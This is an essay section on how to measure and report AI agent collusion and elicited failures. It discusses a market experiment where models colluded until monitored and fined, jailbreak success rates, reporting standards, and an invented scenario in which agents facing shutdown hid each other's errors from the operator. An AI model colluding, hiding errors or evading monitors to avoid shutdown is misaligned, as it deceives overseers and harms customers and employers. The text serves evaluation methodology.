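The share of harm that a measure prevents also needs evidence. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), monitoring and fining language models reduced severe collusion between them from 50% of runs to 5.6%, seemingly preventing a very high share of it. A claim made in July 2026 that governance rather than alignment stops collusion rests on this result, but the experiment cannot support that claim.

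In the simulated market, two firms each make the same two products and decide every round how much of each to produce. The price of a product then follows from the total:

price = α − Q/β

where Q is the total quantity, α is the price at which nobody would buy, and β sets how slowly the price falls as output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each takes over one product and leaves the other alone.

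Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of this market. In one, the agents simply maximised profit. In another, their prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program watched the quantities and market shares and imposed warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. They tested three models and all three pairings of them, with 15 runs of each combination in each version:

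| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% of 90 runs | 44% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The sanctions work by deterrence. Even if a selfish agent does not care about the rule, it has reason to stop colluding if the chance that the institution catches and punishes it, multiplied by the size of the penalty, is at least as large as the profit from colluding. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models, so the drop is more likely to carry over to other models than the exact percentages are. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can change what agents do where a written ban has little effect.

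The study provides no evidence about alignment, because nobody varied how the models were trained, and a written ban in a prompt is not alignment training. To compare training with sanctions, researchers would need to test models with and without training against collusion, each with and without sanctions. Such training might work better than sanctions, or the two might work best together. Price-fixing changed between versions of Claude in Vending-Bench Arena, which suggests that training matters, although Anthropic changed several things at once.

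Even the finding about written bans is less general than it looks. The ban reduced Grok-4 Fast's average collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 on a 0-to-4 scale but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Written instructions also worked well in Keppo and colleagues' pricing game with GPT-5-mini and in Abdullah X's test with confidential files.

The researchers' collusion score is also a problem because it depends on the same measures that the monitoring program used to impose sanctions, which are how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. Agents that learned to avoid fines would therefore get better scores whether or not customers benefited. They also had to learn this by being punished, since 81 of the 90 runs with sanctions included at least one warning, fine or other penalty.

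The score can indicate severe collusion even when customers pay less than they would under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which α was 100, β was 2, and each firm's costs were 40 for one product and 50 for the other. With those values, competing firms would together sell about 73 units of each product at a price of 63.3. Lin's agents often settled on about 80 units of the product that was cheaper for them to make and 5 of the other, which works out to a total of 85 units of each product and a price of 57.5. The scale in *Institutional AI* counts this outcome as severe collusion.

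Total profits fell by 16% under sanctions, but the fines account for some of that, and the published averages do not show how much. To use the threshold, a policymaker would need to know how much less customers paid. The fall from 50% to 5.6% would make s 89%, but only for the agents' pattern of production in a market with two sellers who could not talk to each other.

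## How to report a worst case that was deliberately elicited

Researchers found many of the failures in the earlier experiments by rewriting prompts, adding tools and changing incentives until agents misbehaved. Readers can't interpret a failure found this way unless they know how many attempts it took.

### What a success means after many attempts

Suppose a behaviour has a chance p of appearing in each attempt, and testers make k independent attempts. Each attempt fails to produce the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

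1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly show nothing. The chance of at least one sighting is about 39% in 100 attempts and 87% in 400. Testers could truthfully write "we observed it" after one attempt or after 400, but the two cases support very different estimates of p. The 95% confidence interval for p is 0.006% to 1.4% after one sighting in 400 attempts, and 2.5% to 100% after one sighting in a single attempt.

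Long searches also produce false alarms. Suppose the software that looks for pacts among the fifty insurance agents imagined earlier reports a pact in 1% of runs that have none. Over 400 such runs, the chance of at least one false report is 98%. Testers should read the record of a flagged run and repeat the same configuration before they call the result an existence proof.

A search can also exaggerate a rate. Suppose pacts form in 20% of runs whatever the prompt's wording, and testers try 40 wordings with ten runs each. There is a 74% chance that at least one wording will produce pacts in five or more of its ten runs. If the testers publish only that wording's result, they will report a rate of at least 50% when the true rate is 20%.

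New runs with the chosen wording would correct this error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers adjust prompts and settings on one set of data and report results from another. It also recommends recording which settings they tried and which they discarded. The guide mainly covers simpler tests than group experiments, but the same reasoning applies.

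### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. Their examples concern jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an older one on Llama 2 13B, an early open model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For their own method, they generated 392 replies to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used software to pick the most promising one. For the older method, they generated only one reply. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the gap could come from the number of tries. A fairer comparison would give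 both methods 392 tries per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that makes replies very random, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

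Group experiments can have the same problem. A "collusion rate" could be the share of runs in which agents colluded, or the share of scenarios in which they colluded in at least one of many runs. The second figure will rise as testers add runs, even if the agents don't change.

Even two rates that count the same thing can mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on each system. In another of the paper's examples, two systems both fail in 50% of attempts, and the judge is right 80% of the time for each. The measured failure rate is 60% for the first system, where the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly counts 30% of safe replies as failures. It is 46% for the second, where those figures are 76% and 16%. Similarly, a judge that was better at spotting collusion in one model's writing style could make that model look worse than an equally collusive model.

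Some tests also count harmless behaviour as violations. One study included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. They do not apply their conditions to testers who only want to find examples of bad behaviour.

### What an existing standard covers

The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, designed for tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria and assesses how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Much of it transfers to group experiments with small changes:

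| STREAM asks for | What a group experiment needs |
|---|---|
| The model version and active safeguards | The same information for every agent |
| Prompts, tools and limits on computing | Also who can message whom, who acts first and what each agent gains |
| Average or maximum scores, with the number of runs and a margin of error | The same, with the run as the unit of observation |
| Results under alternative conditions | Results without each aid that the researchers supplied |
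| A human score for comparison | A single agent, or a group with only a public channel |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | The same, stated before the runs begin |
| A prediction of near-term performance | A date after which the rates need a new test |

STREAM covers how testers designed their prompts, but not how many versions they discarded. It also omits communication channels and the dependence between agents in one run.

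Before STREAM was published, even detailed model reports left out some of what it asks for. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025. All three reports fell short on the same seven criteria, including a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Reporting may have improved since. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, gives the dates of its access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and states that OpenAI had disabled biological content filtering.

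*ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) supplies much of what STREAM lacks for groups. Its standard for simulations with language model agents covers channels, the order in which agents act, what they remember and the number of runs. To show why these details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to agree on a letter. The original instructions told the model to answer as an outside observer, and 7 of 20 runs with those instructions settled on the letter M. When the instructions addressed the model as a player, all 20 runs settled on M.

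A reader could easily miss that instruction, and many papers leave out more. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully described how it used its language model. More than a third did not state the number of runs. (One person did all the scoring, so these results are rough.)

Even formatting can affect results. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) in which presenting the same character description as prose, a list or a table changed agents' cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with one model and about 1 point with another. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, which reports the experiment, recommends that researchers vary such details before drawing conclusions.

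### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm a person could do after getting round them, while tests with safeguards show how well they work.

In a small test of four models, GPT-4o and o1 knew similar amounts about dangerous chemistry, each answering 70% to 75% of questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%, so a report on knowledge alone would have made them look equally dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about as often as o1 but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so o1 would have looked no more dangerous than Claude if the report had covered only refusals.

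Bowen and colleagues argue that testing the safeguards on a harmless model shows whether they are ready for a more capable one. This is their reply to the possible objection that a developer needs only one good argument, either that the model cannot do harm or that it reliably refuses to. They accept that their proposal deals with misuse by people and not with models that pursue harmful goals of their own.

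The case for reporting results both with and without safeguards still applies to groups of agents, where safeguards include monitors and limits on what agents can access. In Abdullah X's experiment with confidential files, agents broke the rule in 46 of 384 episodes without safeguards and in none with the stronger software guard. Reporting only the zero would not have shown whether the guard was necessary.

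The version of a model without safeguards is not always the most dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored lower on two chemical and biological tests without its safeguards than with them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

### A reporting form for group experiments

The form below combines these recommendations. It describes the invented insurance experiment, in which agents agreed to approve each other's mistakes, and adds new invented figures.

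| What to report | Entry for the insurance experiment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Existence proof, and a conditional rate for one scenario. No estimate of prevalence. |
| Instructions, tools and rewards | Instructions: process claims accurately; the operator will switch off any agent with too many errors. Tools: a shared message board and the power to approve each other's work. Reward: avoiding shutdown. Safeguards: monitoring of the board switched off. |
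| Configurations tried and discarded | 25 tried, with ten runs each, and 24 discarded. Pacts appeared under four of the 25. All results below come from new runs. |
| Runs and agents | 100 runs of 50 agents. Pacts in 60 runs (95% interval: 50% to 69%), involving 600 of 5,000 agents. |
| Results without each aid, and with safeguards | Without the threat of shutdown: 0 of 100 runs. Without the message board: 4 of 100. With monitoring: 9 of 100. |
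| Models in which the effect did not appear | Two of four other models, with 100 runs each. The remaining two formed pacts in 12 and 35 runs. |
| Known resemblance to deployment | Two insurers use similar message boards. The share of operators that threaten agents with shutdown is unknown. Agents mentioned a possible test in 15 runs, nine of which had a pact. |
| Expiry date | Rates: 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions or tools change. Existence proof: none. |

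The discarded configurations show that pacts depended on details of the set-up, since 21 of the 25 produced none. Without that row, readers could take the 60% as typical of what happens when agents share a message board.

An aid is anything researchers supply that agents might not have elsewhere, such as the private channel Nakamura and colleagues gave to pairs of agents. If the insurance agents also shared a folder of files, the laboratory would have to remove both the folder and the message board to find out whether pacts depend on the agents having a way to communicate.

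Listing the models that formed no pacts prevents readers from assuming that every model behaves alike. It does not prove that those models are safe, because a model that formed no pacts in 100 runs could still form them in up to about 3% of runs, by the rule of three.

Evaluation awareness does not seem to have affected the result. Pacts formed in 9 of the 15 runs in which agents mentioned a test and in 51 of the other 85, 60% in both cases.

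An expiry date is useful only if somebody acts on it. SecureBio publishes corrections to its reports when it finds errors or changes its opinion. A laboratory could similarly update its report when a rate expires, by adding a new result or marking the old one out of date.

### Correcting a headline

A newspaper might report the insurance experiment under the headline "60% of AI agents secretly conspire against their employers". The 60% is the share of runs, and only 12% of agents joined a pact. The headline also leaves out the threat of shutdown and generalizes from one model to all AI agents. Readers would probably assume the figure describes real workplaces.

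A better headline would be "AI agents facing shutdown hid each other's errors in 60 of 100 tests". The article's first sentence could add that the behaviour disappeared without the threat of shutdown and that two of the five models never showed it.

The opposite mistake would be to report that AI agents collude only under threat. The laboratory ran 100 tests without the threat, which is too few to exclude a collusion rate of 1% or 2%.

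### When details could help attackers

A full account of how to make agents collude could help someone who wants them to collude. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), suggests a tiered approach for biological safety tests. Developers would publish the general method, main findings and limitations, but share detailed methods only with trusted experts and agencies, and specific weaknesses only with people who need to act on them. They could share a weakness more widely once it was fixed, or after a set time such as 12 months.

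Most of the form could be public under this scheme, because an attacker learns little from the number of runs or discarded configurations. The exact wording of a prompt, or the trick that agents used to get past a monitor, could help an attacker more. The laboratory could publish how many hours it spent on elicitation and give the details to a government institute. The published report would then include a statement from the institute about what it had checked, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for STREAM.

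A list of the models in which the effect did not appear can reveal by elimination which models are vulnerable, and the Frontier Model Forum would sometimes keep a vulnerable model's identity private. Weaknesses in how agents from different companies communicate may have no single owner who can fix them, so the laboratory should set a publication date in advance instead of waiting for a fix.

Secrecy is harder to justify when a developer claims that its agents cannot collude, because outsiders need the details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness for such claims.

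### The burden on exploratory work

The form may discourage researchers who try many ideas in an afternoon, and some surprising results might never be reported. Adding documentation can also do little good. Zhou He (2026), in *VISA*, argues that extensions to the main standard for describing simulations have added work without making results correspondingly easier to reproduce.

The amount of reporting work should depend on the claim. Someone who reports only an existence proof could describe the conditions, give the number of attempts and write "not tested" in several other rows. Software can count attempts automatically, and researchers who did not keep count can say so, which would warn readers not to infer a rate. Downes and colleagues needed only one configuration file and a results section to document their own study, but they have not measured how much work this would take other researchers.

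Removing each aid takes the most resources because it requires new runs, but a few runs are enough to detect a large effect. If pacts form in 60% of runs and the threat of shutdown makes no difference, the chance of seeing no pacts in five runs without the threat is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Seeing none would therefore be good evidence that the threat matters.

Researchers who leave most of the form blank should still keep complete logs. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to correct the comparison between the two jailbreaks.
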